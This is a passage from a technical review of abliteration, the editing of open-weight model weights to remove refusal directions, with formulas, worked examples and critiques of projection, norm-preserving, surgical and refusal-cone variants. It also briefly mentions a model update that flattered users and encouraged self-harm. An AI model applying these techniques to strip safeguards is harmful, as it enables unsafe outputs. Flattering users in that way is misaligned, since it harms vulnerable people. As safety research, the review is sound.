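# Refinements of Abliteration Beyond a Single Refusal Direction

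## How removing one refusal direction works and where it falls short

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, usually with a stock opening such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Abliteration removes this behaviour by directly editing a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, whereas fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples. Someone who abliterates a model runs it on harmful and harmless prompts, compares its internal activations, and uses the comparison to alter some of the weights. The original version, from 2024, removed a single direction from the activations. Researchers and independent developers have since proposed many variations, mostly because the original edit disturbs behaviour unrelated to refusal or leaves some refusals in place.

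The edit requires access to a model's weights, so it concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why few of these safeguards work for a downloaded model. Users can switch off any filter that came with it, the developer cannot see what they do, and nobody can recall the copies. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Refusal is one of the few safeguards built into the weights, so anyone who has them can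 remove it.

How much abliteration adds to this problem is debatable. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which introduced the edit, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) estimated that it cost less than five dollars of computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. They argued that it did not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, because fine-tuning could already remove refusal. Casper and colleagues support this point by counting thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned for that purpose. But they also argue that because enough fine-tuning defeats any safeguard, defences can realistically aim only to make tampering onerous. By that standard, abliteration matters even though fine-tuning already works, because it is cheap and needs neither a training run nor examples of harmful answers.

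### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token. This running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced this way of describing the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model stores for that token. It then passes through dozens of layers, and each layer makes two additions to it:

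x̃ = x + Attn(x)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every next token.

Each part ends by multiplying its result by a weight matrix (the attention output projection or the MLP down-projection) and adding the product to the stream. Apart from the embeddings and any constant bias terms, nothing else writes to the stream, so editing a small set of matrices can control what the whole model can represent there.

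Abliteration also relies on the widely held hypothesis that models store each concept as a direction in the residual stream, and that an activation expresses the concept more strongly the further it extends along that direction. The dot product of the activation with a unit vector in that direction measures how far it extends.

### Estimating the direction and removing it

The usual estimate of the refusal direction is the difference in means. Run the model on harmful prompts and average the activations to get μ; do the same with harmless prompts to get ν; subtract:

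r = μ − ν, and r̂ = r / ‖r‖

The hat in r̂ means the vector has been scaled to length one. Suppose the residual stream had two coordinates, with a mean of (5, 7) on harmful prompts and (2, 3) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ is (0.6, 0.8).

Arditi and colleagues averaged the model's activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They computed a separate difference in means for each layer and for several token positions at the end of the prompt, which gave them a pool of candidate directions. They rejected candidates that failed to induce refusal when added, and candidates whose removal noticeably changed the model's output on harmless prompts. From the rest, they picked the direction whose removal suppressed refusal most on a further set of prompts.

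The edit itself is one line of algebra, applied to each matrix W that writes to the stream:

W' = W − λ r̂ r̂ᵀ W

For any input, r̂ᵀW gives the amount of the matrix's output that lies along r̂. Multiplying by r̂ turns that amount back into a vector, and the subtraction removes it from the output. The number λ is the fraction removed, so λ = 1 removes the whole component and λ = 0.5 removes half.

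If r̂ is again (0.6, 0.8) and a matrix would have written (2, 1) to the stream, the component of that output along r̂ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Full removal subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along r̂ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Removal also shortens the output from about 2.24 to 1. Norm preservation, a later refinement, tries to undo this side effect.

One can get the same result without touching the weights, by deleting the component from the activations while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues call this directional ablation and prove that the two are equivalent. Suppose the stream x has nothing along r̂ when a matrix adds its output Wt, where t is the matrix's input. Deleting the component afterwards gives

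x + Wt − r̂ r̂ᵀ(x + Wt) = x + (W − r̂ r̂ᵀW)t

because r̂ᵀx is zero. The right-hand side is what the edited matrix would have produced, and the same reasoning then applies at the next matrix. The proof assumes that the edit covers everything that writes to the stream, embeddings included. Not every later version does. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, edited only the two matrices in each layer, so whatever the embeddings contribute along r̂ stayed in the stream.

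### What the first experiments found

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablating the direction lowered refusal rates, and the models produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction raised refusal rates on 100 harmless instructions. One Gemma model, asked for the health benefits of yoga, replied that it could not help because yoga can be dangerous. These results are much better evidence than a correlation between the direction and refusal would be, because ablation shows that the direction is necessary for refusal in these models and addition shows that it is sufficient.

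Arditi and colleagues call it the "refusal direction" because of what it does, but say it might equally represent a concept like "harm" or "danger". If it does encode danger, removing it could change how a model reasons about danger even in conversations that don't involve refusal. They also present the paper as an existence proof and say their extraction method is probably not the best one.

### Two measurements

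Residual refusal is the share of harmful test prompts that the edited model still refuses. If a model refuses 900 of 1,000 such prompts before the edit and 200 after it, its residual refusal is 20%. The test prompts should not be ones used to choose the edit.

The simplest way to detect refusals is to search for stock phrases, but Arditi and colleagues show that this can misclassify responses in both directions. An edited Llama 3 model, asked to prove that the Earth is flat, explained that it is round, an answer with no refusal phrase and no harmful content. Another model opened with a refusal and then answered the harmful request. They therefore added a second score from a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. Young uses a model to label each response, and notes that nobody has checked this model against human labels on the output of edited models.

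The other common measurement asks how much the edit changed the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln( P(i) / Q(i) )

The sum runs over all outcomes i. Suppose a model can begin its answer with only two tokens. The original gives them probabilities P = (0.9, 0.1) and the edited model gives Q = (0.8, 0.2). Then

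KL(P‖Q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037 nats

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. It is not symmetric, and swapping P and Q here gives about 0.044, so a comparison between methods has to use the same order.

Work on abliteration usually measures KL divergence only on the first token of the reply, averaged over a set of harmless prompts. This is quick to compute because the model never has to write out an answer, but it can miss errors later in the reply. An abliterated model could begin every reply as it did before the change and still get the arithmetic wrong three sentences later. Young found that a low first-token divergence did not guarantee a small loss of capability.

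### Ordinary behaviour along the refusal direction

Full removal sets the component along r̂ to zero for every prompt. This would do no damage if the component were normally zero on ordinary prompts, but there is no reason to expect that it is. In the two-coordinate illustration, the components along r̂ are 8.6 for the harmful mean (5, 7) and 3.6 for the harmless mean (2, 3). Ablation moves both means to (−0.16, 0.12). This closes the gap between them, as intended, but also shrinks the average harmless activation from length 3.6 to 0.2. A real residual stream has far more coordinates, so losing one changes the activation proportionally less, but the same kind of problem remains.

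Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, made this objection and proposed a correction. After deleting an activation's component along r̂, they add back the component that the harmless mean has:

v' = v − r̂ r̂ᵀv + r̂ r̂ᵀν

In the illustration, this correction puts both means at (2, 3), where the harmless one started. The function is "affine" because it includes a constant term, whereas plain ablation is purely linear. On a recurrent, non-transformer model, plain ablation produced nonsense, while the corrected version produced coherent text. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and concluded that plain ablation was too strong an intervention in that model, though not in Llama 2. The size of the problem therefore depends on how far a model's ordinary activations lie from zero along r̂. Their correction works on activations while the model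 runs. A weight matrix without a bias term can only multiply its input, not add a constant, which is one reason later weight edits protect the harmless mean by adjusting the direction itself.

The side effects looked small in early benchmarks, where Arditi and colleagues measured an average loss below 1% on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, on which all 13 models scored 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points lower. Arditi and colleagues suggest that some change is unsurprising there because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes resemble what models refuse. Later comparisons of abliteration tools found much larger losses on general tests in some cases.

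That explanation does not cover the results in Fafuła (2026), *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*. Fafuła gave two open models and their abliterated counterparts identical briefings and had them make 21,600 predictions about whether Polish shares would rise or fall in the coming week. The unedited models never refused this task, so there were no refusals to remove, yet the edited models predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in one model family and 7.4 in the other. Stated confidence fell very slightly in the first family and rose clearly in the second, so a simple loss of inhibition cannot explain the results. The same maker produced both edited models, and the results may partly reflect that maker's method. Still, the edits changed the models' judgement on a task far removed from harmful requests, and a test of knowledge or arithmetic would not have detected the change.

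### Refusal that survives the edit

Removing one direction often leaves much of a model's refusal behavior intact. Arditi and colleagues tested edited models on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and measured the share of responses that a classifier judged to be harmful compliance. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the share was 79.9% when the prompt contained only the request, but 22.6% when it also included Llama 2's default system prompt, which tells the model to be safe. For the largest Llama 2 model, the share fell from 62.9% to 4.4%. The edited weights were the same in both conditions, so these models could still refuse when the prompt told them to be safe. Adding a system prompt made little difference for Qwen models, even when the researchers used Llama 2's.

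Young tested newer models and found that they still refused between 20.6% and 90.1% of harmful prompts after the difference-in-means edit. These figures come from a fixed search budget and a cap on first-token KL divergence, so someone willing to damage the model more could probably remove more refusals. The remaining refusals may occur because refusal depends on more than one direction, as work on refusal cones proposes, because later layers compensate for what the edit removed, or because the estimated direction is a poor one. Young did not measure which of these was at work. They call for different remedies, since removing extra directions does not fix a bad estimate of the first.

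### Differences between models

The two ends of Young's range come from applying the same procedure to different models. Qwen2.5-7B refused 72.1% of the prompts before the edit and 20.6% after it. Gemma-4-31B went from refusing 89.3% to refusing 90.1%, so the edit failed. Part of the reason may be that Gemma 4 rescales the output of each matrix before adding it to the residual stream, which can restore some of the direction that the edit removed.

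In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) applied the same procedure to 24 open models with between 0.6 billion and a trillion parameters. Some lost almost all their refusals and others hardly changed. The type of safety training and the architecture predicted the outcome best, while the number of parameters did not explain the differences. The exact rates deserve some caution because the researchers work for a security company and counted refusals by matching phrases, but the counting method is unlikely to account for such a wide spread.

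Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, also point to training. They compared versions of one small model that differed only in their safety data, and concluded that safety resting on refusal examples alone was the easiest to remove. Among the widely used open models in the same study, Llama 3.3 lost the most refusal and Qwen3 lost none. But Qwen3 may have kept its refusals because the edit removed the wrong direction. The researchers centred the harmful and harmless activations separately, subtracting each group's own average, and then took the direction of greatest remaining variation. This removes the gap between the two averages, which the usual difference-in-means estimate relies on.

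## Sparing harmless behaviour: projection and norm preservation on Gemma 3

The original edit moves the average harmless activation along with the harmful one. Marshall and colleagues corrected this by adding a constant, which cannot be stored in a weight matrix without a bias term. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the developer Jim Lai published a series of edits meant to do the same without a constant. Lai worked mainly on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, one of Google's open models.

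### Projecting out the harmless mean

The first of these edits, which Lai (2025) described in *Projected Abliteration*, adds one subtraction before the usual removal. Write ν̂ for the harmless mean scaled to length one. Then

r_proj = r − (r · ν̂) ν̂

Suppose the harmless mean is (3, 0) and the harmful mean is (2, 2). The difference in means is (−1, 2), and ν̂ is (1, 0). Their dot product is −1, so subtracting the projection gives (−1, 2) − (−1)(1, 0) = (0, 2). This normalizes to (0, 1), and the edit removes that direction from the weights as usual.

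The three approaches do different things to the two means:

| Intervention | Harmless mean | Harmful mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Plain removal | (2.4, 1.2) | (2.4, 1.2) |
| Affine correction | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Projected removal | (3, 0) | (2, 0) |

Plain removal moves both means to the same new point. Projected removal leaves the harmless mean where it is, because that mean has no component along (0, 1). For the same reason, the constant in the affine correction, r̂ r̂ᵀν, is zero for this direction, so editing the weights is enough. However, the harmful mean only moves to (2, 0), one unit short of the harmless mean. The edit can also still change individual harmless prompts, because it deletes any component they have along (0, 1).

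The affine correction closes the gap completely and also allows steering toward or away from refusal. Marshall and colleagues add a term, αr, to the corrected activation. Setting α = 0 gives every prompt the harmless mean's component along r, and α = 1 gives it the harmful mean's. The correction has already removed the prompt's own component, so the outcome should depend only on α. Adding αr to the original activation lacks this property, because at α = 0 nothing changes and the model still refuses harmful prompts.

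Marshall and colleagues tested the method on ten models and got more consistent control than with addition alone. But on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, they had to overshoot, setting α to about −0.5 or 1.5, before harmful and harmless prompts drew refusals at nearly the same rate. Giving two prompts the same component along r therefore does not make the model treat them the same. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the estimated direction is flawed or that deleting it does not fully erase the concept. A more sophisticated erasure technique did not help and often made control worse.

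### The argument over the rationale

Lai's case for projection starts from a measurement of cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after both are scaled to length one. On Gemma 3, the refusal direction had a positive cosine similarity with the harmful mean and a negative one with the harmless mean. Lai concluded that refusal consists of a push towards refusing and a separate push away from complying. On this view, an edit should remove only the first, because the second involves the model's normal handling of acceptable requests, which training had already tuned.

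The signs are weak evidence for two separate pushes, because simple geometry produces them. If both means have length L and the angle between them is θ, then

r · μ = L²(1 − cos θ) and r · ν = −L²(1 − cos θ)

The first is positive and the second negative for any two different vectors of equal length, whatever they represent. Lai also listed more modest readings of the component along the harmless mean: it could be an unimportant difference between contexts, something refusal needs, or sampling noise.

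The developer of Heretic, a tool that automatically searches for the strength of the edit, questioned in the comments under *Projected Abliteration* why the model would learn to represent non-compliance and refusal separately. The developer argued that the training data paired harmless prompts with compliant answers and harmful prompts with refusals, and contained no non-compliance other than refusal. The developer also thought Lai had the logic backwards, because removing a push away from compliance should move the model towards compliance.

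Lai replied that the problem arises on harmless prompts, where the model already behaves as it was trained to. The edit would change that behaviour, perhaps causing "overcompliance" and hallucination.

Each claim is right about a different kind of prompt, as the two-coordinate example shows. On harmful prompts, plain removal raises the first coordinate from 2 to 2.4, closer to the harmless value of 3. On harmless prompts, it lowers the same coordinate from 3 to 2.4. Projection gives up the gain on harmful prompts to avoid the loss on harmless ones. Neither claim requires the model to represent two separate pushes. How good the tradeoff is depends on how much of a model's refusal lies along its harmless mean, which has to be measured.

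When the Heretic developer tried projection, the search settled on slightly worse combinations of refusals and first-token KL divergence, though the developer added that this did not make the idea wrong in general. First-token divergence would also miss a benefit that appears later in the answer. Heretic later adopted the method, and Young lists projection and the row-length restoration that Lai proposed next as the tool's defaults for direction-based editing.

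Lai's edited Gemma 3 answered harmful test prompts but still added warnings and disclaimers. Lai took this as confirmation of a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. If they do, an edit could stop a model from refusing without removing its representation of harmfulness. The warnings are consistent with this, but an incomplete edit could equally explain them. Separate encoding would also be a problem for the difference in means. Harmful and harmless prompts differ both in how dangerous they are and in whether the model refuses them, so subtracting one average from the other mixes the two signals.

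### Outlier activations

A few coordinates of Gemma 3's residual stream had far larger values than the rest. Both harmful and harmless prompts produced these values, so the mean activations for the two sets pointed in almost the same direction. Lai had to correct for this before any of these methods worked. Without the correction, models edited with the conventional method no longer wrote grammatical text.

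Adding a third coordinate to the example shows how that can happen. Let the harmless mean be (3, 0, 100) and the harmful mean (2, 2, 103). This outlier coordinate raises their cosine similarity from 0.71 to above 0.999. It differs by only 3% between the two means, but it is still the largest component of their difference, which is now (−1, 2, 3). Removing this direction to suppress refusal moves the harmless mean to about (24, −42, 36), which badly distorts the representation of ordinary prompts.

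Lai's remedy was to Winsorize each activation before averaging, which means replacing every value beyond a threshold with the threshold itself. With a threshold of 5, both large coordinates in the example become 5, and the difference returns to (−1, 2, 0). Lai clipped activations only to estimate the direction, so the model still has its outliers when it runs.

Projection would also have removed nearly all of the outlier in this example, since subtracting the part of (−1, 2, 3) that lies along the harmless mean leaves about (−1.09, 2, 0.03). Lai used clipping and projection together, so the Gemma 3 results do not show how much each contributed.

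Outliers also cause a numerical problem. Gemma 3's weights come in a 16-bit format that can only represent values around 1,000 in steps of 4, so a difference of 1 between two averages of that size disappears. Lai therefore did the intermediate arithmetic in 32 bits.

Lai attributes the outliers to the activation function in Gemma 3's MLPs, and reports that a 12-billion-parameter Nemo model needed no clipping. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't establish the cause. Very large activations in a few coordinates are common in language models, and researchers have mostly regarded them as artifacts to manage. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim argue instead that they are useful, for example in detecting symbolic and quantitative patterns or specialist terms. If Gemma 3's outliers are of this kind, an edit that disturbs them could damage arithmetic or technical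 knowledge while leaving casual conversation intact.

### Restoring the length of each row

Lai's next concern was the size of the weights. Each row of a weight matrix produces one coordinate of the output, and removing a direction changes the lengths of the rows by different amounts. Lai (2025), in *Norm-Preserving Biprojected Abliteration*, argues that this upsets the relative scale of activations to which training had adapted the model's normalisation layers. The proposed edit separates each row into a length and a direction, removes refusal from the directions, and then puts the lengths back:

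mᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖, Ŵᵢ = Wᵢ / mᵢ

Ŵ' = Ŵ − λ r̂ r̂ᵀŴ

W_new,ᵢ = mᵢ Ŵ'ᵢ / ‖Ŵ'ᵢ‖

Here Wᵢ is the i-th row, and λ is again the fraction removed. This step combined with projection is called MPOA.

Restoring the lengths gives up exact removal. Let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Full removal turns the rows into (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), whose lengths are 0.8 and 0.6. Scaling both back to length 1 gives (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). What the new matrix writes along r̂ is

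r̂ᵀW_new = 0.6 × (0.8, −0.6) + 0.8 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−0.16, 0.12)

This has length 0.2. Before the edit the length was 1, and after plain removal it would have been 0.

The remainder is less of a problem than its size suggests. The original matrix wrote most strongly along r̂ when its input was (0.6, 0.8), and the new matrix writes nothing for that input. The remainder comes from inputs at right angles to that one, which previously contributed nothing along r̂. When all rows have the same length and λ = 1, any matrix loses its old signal along r̂ in this way and gains some unrelated content.

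The same steps remove less of the component along r̂ when the rows of W differ in length. If the first row is (10, 0) instead of (1, 0), the component falls only from 6.05 to 5.2, and the old signal no longer cancels. This two-coordinate example exaggerates the effect of rescaling, because a typical row in a real matrix with thousands of rows barely changes length. But a wide spread of row lengths could still leave much of the refusal direction in place, and outlier coordinates make such a spread plausible.

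The subtraction is a rank-one change, meaning it adds the product of one column and one row to the matrix. Lai describes the whole edit this way, but it generally isn't rank-one because it also rescales each row separately. In the identity example, the total change has rank two. Young therefore approximated the restored lengths with a low-rank update, a change written as the product of two thin matrices.

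Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 normalise each output and multiply every coordinate by a learned gain, which also interferes with exact removal. Suppose an edited matrix writes (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along the removed direction (0.6, 0.8). With gains of 1 and 2, the stream receives a multiple of (0.8, −1.2), whose component along that direction is −0.48. In a later test on newer models, Young ran an extra version of MPOA that corrects for the gains.

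Lai's later variant, ORBA, is based on reflection, which preserves length exactly. Reflecting a matrix's output is the same as setting λ = 2 in the ordinary removal formula. For example, if r̂ is (0.6, 0.8), the output (2, 1) becomes (−0.4, −2.2), and its length stays at √5. But its component along r̂ changes from 2 to −2, so a plain reflection reverses the refusal signal instead of removing it. No linear edit can remove a direction and preserve the length of every output, because an output lying entirely along that direction would have to become zero.

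### The return of refusal

Between the projected and norm-preserving versions, Lai tried an edit called biprojection. Lai often measured the refusal direction in one layer and removed it from other layers, whose harmless means point in different directions. Biprojection therefore also removes from the refusal direction any component along the harmless mean of the layer being edited. With this change, some refusals came back.

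Lai attributes their return to self-repair, the tendency of later layers to compensate for damage to earlier ones. Lai draws on *The Hydra Effect* (2023), in which McGrath and colleagues disabled individual layers and, by Lai's account, saw others restore about 70% of the original computation. On this view, an edit has to change many layers at once so that the rest of the model can't compensate.

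Self-repair may well occur in these models, but it does not explain why refusal returned when it did, because compensation could have occurred just as easily under ordinary projection, which Lai had reported as successful. A simpler possibility is that the second projection removed some of the refusal signal from the direction itself, so the edit had less to delete. The self-repair account also fits poorly with the norm-preserving version, which kept both projections and still got past refusals, since preserving row lengths does nothing obvious to stop compensation. Lai did not measure compensation in Gemma 3.

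Refusals also persisted when Lai edited fewer layers. This is consistent with self-repair, but also with the simpler explanation that many layers write refusal to the residual stream and the unedited ones continue to do so. Distinguishing the two would require checking whether the unedited layers write more refusal after the edit than before.

How Lai chose the direction may also matter. Lai ranked the layers by the distance between the two means, relative to their lengths, multiplied by one minus their cosine similarity. This score favours layers that separate harmful from harmless prompts. Such layers are easier to find than layers that control refusal, which Arditi and colleagues tested for. Lai also reports that removing each layer's own direction from that layer worked less well than removing a few selected directions from many layers, but could not explain why.

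### What the leaderboard scores can support

Lai compared versions of Gemma 3 on the UGI Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, using the UGI score to judge how well the edit had removed refusal and the NatInt score to measure reasoning. The UGI score is only a rough guide to a model's willingness to answer, which the leaderboard lists separately.

| Version of Gemma 3 12B | UGI | NatInt |
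|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.58 | 18.72 |
| Standard abliteration | 32.08 | 18.64 |
| Norm-preserving, biprojected | 32.61 | 21.33 |

Lai concludes that the new edit improved reasoning, and suggests that safety training had been suppressing abilities which the edit released. But the standard edit raised the UGI score almost as much and left NatInt unchanged. If removing refusal released hidden ability, the standard edit should have raised NatInt too, unless it also did enough damage to cancel the gain almost exactly. That could have happened, but we can't tell from two scores.

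The comparison is also statistically uncertain because it covers one model, with one score per version and no repeated runs to show how much NatInt varies by chance. The norm-preserving version was the highest-scoring of several that Lai had submitted to the same leaderboard, and the best of several attempts tends to look better than it is. It also differs from the standard edit in both its direction and its row lengths, so we can't attribute its score to norm preservation in particular. Still, the scores make it unlikely that this edit badly damaged whatever NatInt measures, which is useful to know because the uncorrected method had left the model unable to write grammatical sentences.

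### Protecting chosen abilities

Projection protects one direction, the average over whatever harmless prompts the developer picked. *Surgical Refusal Ablation* (Cristofano, 2026) extends this protection to a list of abilities and styles, such as logic, mathematics, coding and the grammar of negative commands. Cristofano computes a direction for each as the difference in means between two small sets of prompts. In a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of about −0.22 with the logic direction and 0.18 with the coding direction, so removing it would also disturb some of what the model represents along those two directions.

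The method subtracts the part of the refusal direction that the protected directions can predict. If A is a matrix with the protected directions as its columns, it finds

w = argmin ‖r − Aw‖² + ρ‖w‖²

and uses r − Aw as the cleaned direction. The second term, known as a ridge penalty, keeps the coefficients small when protected directions overlap. It also makes the protection incomplete. With a single protected direction of length one, a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the overlap survives, or about 9% when ρ is 0.1. With ρ = 0 and the harmless mean as the only protected direction, the method reduces to Lai's projection.

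Cristofano compared it with standard ablation on five models:

| Model | Refusal before | Refusal, standard | Refusal, surgical | First-token KL, standard | First-token KL, surgical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 83.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.622 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 84.0% | 0% | 0% | 2.088 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.8% | 42% | 2% | 1.337 | 0.016 |
| Ministral-3B | 95.5% | 0% | 2% | 0.097 | 0.018 |
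| Ministral-14B | 91.9% | 12% | 0% | 0.723 | 0.026 |

Divergence falls sharply in every model. But these values are not comparable with most others in the literature, because Cristofano measured them on encyclopedia text instead of harmless requests and put the edited model first in the formula.

It is less clear that cleaning the direction caused the improvement. In the first pass on the smallest Qwen model, a regression on the list of concepts explained only about 3.5% of the refusal direction's variance, so removing that part turned the direction by only about 11 degrees. Small changes can matter when they avoid a very large activation, as the outlier example shows. But the surgical method also varies the edit's strength by layer and repeats the procedure with prompts that the model still refuses. Either of these could account for part of the difference, and Cristofano did not test them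 separately. The prompts used to measure refusal also appear to be the ones used to compute the direction, which would make the near-zero refusal rates optimistic.

The evidence on capability is indirect. Cristofano measured perplexity on 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 programming problems. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns higher probability to a given text. The largest increase was 0.04, and most values fell. But at each step the model is given the correct solution so far and only has to predict the next token, so the test does not show that it could have solved the problem. Cristofano prefers perplexity because accuracy can hide gradual damage, which is a fair reason to report both. The mathematics and programming results also omit standard ablation, so they cannot show that the surgical method protects those abilities better.

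The repeated passes did reveal a change in the refusal direction. At first, the part that the list could explain consisted mostly of concepts related to deception and privacy, but by the third pass the deception component had nearly vanished and uncertainty dominated. Cristofano describes the model as shifting from saying that it could not allow something to saying that it did not know. An automatic judge that looks only for explicit refusals would have counted that shift as a success, but Cristofano's judge also counted deflections and non-answers as refusals.

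A null-space constraint restricts which inputs are affected by an edit to a weight matrix, whereas the methods above restrict what the edit may change in the matrix's output. The constraint comes from AlphaEdit, a technique for altering individual facts in a model without disturbing others. If ΔW is the intended change to a matrix, the constrained change is ΔW P, where P removes every input direction that the harmless prompts use. For a harmless input t, Pt is zero, so the edit leaves the matrix's output unchanged.

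This guarantee is stronger than projection's because it covers each harmless input in the set, not just their average. Cristofano presents the surgical method as an application of the same principle, but the method lacks this guarantee. Although it preserves the matrix's output along protected directions, a harmless prompt can still lose any component it has along the cleaned refusal direction.

The constraint can also block the edit. Suppose harmless inputs lie along (1, 0). P reduces a harmful input of (1, 1) to (0, 1), but it reduces (1, 0.1) to (0, 0.1), which leaves a tenth as much for the edit to act on. Young warns of this problem when harmful and harmless activations share directions, but did not test the method. A more varied set of harmless prompts makes the problem worse. Once those prompts span every input direction, P is zero and the edit changes nothing, so a usable version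 has to leave some directions unprotected where harmless prompts use them only weakly.

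## Refusal cones: several directions learned by gradient descent

The edits described so far start from a difference in means, whose effect on refusal has to be tested afterwards. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead specified what a refusal direction should do and used gradient descent to search for a vector that does it. When they searched for several vectors at once, they found regions of the residual stream in which most of the directions they tried controlled refusal.

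### Learning a direction from its effects

The model's weights stay frozen during the search, and only a vector r of length one changes. It starts out random, and a loss with three parts measures how badly it does its job:

L = a L_ablate + b L_add + c L_retain

L_ablate is small if the model answers harmful requests once r is removed from its residual stream. L_add is small if the model refuses harmless requests once r is added. Both use cross-entropy, which is −ln p for each token of a target reply, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The loss is 2.3 for a token with probability 0.1 and 0.22 for one with probability 0.8. L_retain is the KL divergence between the original model and the ablated one on harmless requests, averaged over about 30 tokens instead of only the first. The constants a, b and c weight the three terms in L. Gradient descent computes how a small change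 to each coordinate of r would change L, moves r in the direction that lowers L, rescales r to length one and repeats.

The search needs both of the first two parts, because a direction that causes refusal when added doesn't necessarily end refusal when removed. When Wollschläger and colleagues left out the ablation loss on Llama 3 8B, removing the learned direction gave an attack success of about 20%, compared with over 80% when they used a mixture of the two losses. Attack success is an automatic judge's score for how often the model gives a harmful answer.

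The model itself generated the target replies, with its difference-in-means direction removed or added. The search trains the learned direction to reproduce the effects of that older estimate, so the two are not entirely independent.

On seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, removing the learned direction suppressed refusal about as well as removing the difference in means. Attack success was 80.3% against 79.7% on Llama 3 8B, and 76.8% against 79.1% on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Removing the learned direction also lowered TruthfulQA scores less, reducing the loss by 40% on average across the models. That Gemma model's score fell from 61.1 to 56.7 when the learned direction was removed, and to 52.8 when the difference in means was removed. If a different direction removes as much refusal with a smaller loss, some of the loss must have come from the way Arditi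 and colleagues estimated theirs. They had suggested another cause, which is that TruthfulQA's questions resemble what models refuse.

### From a direction to a cone

To find a cone, the search learns N vectors b₁, …, b_N, each of length one and all at right angles to one another. The cone is every combination of them with non-negative weights:

R = { λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N : every λᵢ ≥ 0, not all zero }

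With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). If adding b₁ and adding b₂ both push the model towards refusing, adding (0.6, −0.8) would push it towards refusal along the first axis and away from it along the second. Requiring non-negative weights excludes such mixtures.

Testing a cone means removing a single direction in it, such as (0.6, 0.8), and leaving everything orthogonal to that direction in place. This is easy to confuse with removing the refusal subspace spanned by b₁ and b₂, which deletes both coordinates.

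At each step, the search computes the loss for the basis vectors and for random directions between them, then makes the basis vectors orthogonal again. The basis vectors are the edges of the cone, where the effect tends to fail first, so they have a separate loss term. Wollschläger and colleagues then drew 256 random directions from each finished cone, removed each one separately and measured attack success. They spread the samples evenly over the cone, because averaging the basis vectors with random weights and rescaling the result would have put too many samples near the edges.

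They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. As dimensions were added, however, more of the sampled directions had low attack success. This decline began at fewer dimensions in small Qwen 2.5 models than in large ones, and in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 the worst directions became clearly weaker at five dimensions. Larger models may support larger cones because their residual streams have more coordinates, with 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one. Inducing refusal was easier than removing it, and nearly every sampled direction could induce it, even in the larger cones.

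The dimension reported for a model's refusal cone, such as five, depends on how many weak directions one is willing to accept. By definition, every direction in the cone controls refusal, but some of the sampled directions barely did. When no basis had vectors that all worked, the procedure kept the basis whose sampled directions worked best.

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a different behaviour in *From Directions to Cones*: answering "yes" or "no" to simple factual statements. They measured how often removing a sampled direction turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, this happened every time for cones of one to five dimensions. In the smallest Gemma 2, the rate fell from 100% to 27.1% as the cones gained dimensions. Cones therefore also occur outside safety training, and larger models have an advantage here too.

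The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave a stranger result, 45.1% at two dimensions but 78.9% at four. A four-dimensional cone contains many two-dimensional ones, so the two-dimensional search probably missed a better solution. The measured dimension may therefore depend partly on how well the search worked.

### How one signal can produce a cone

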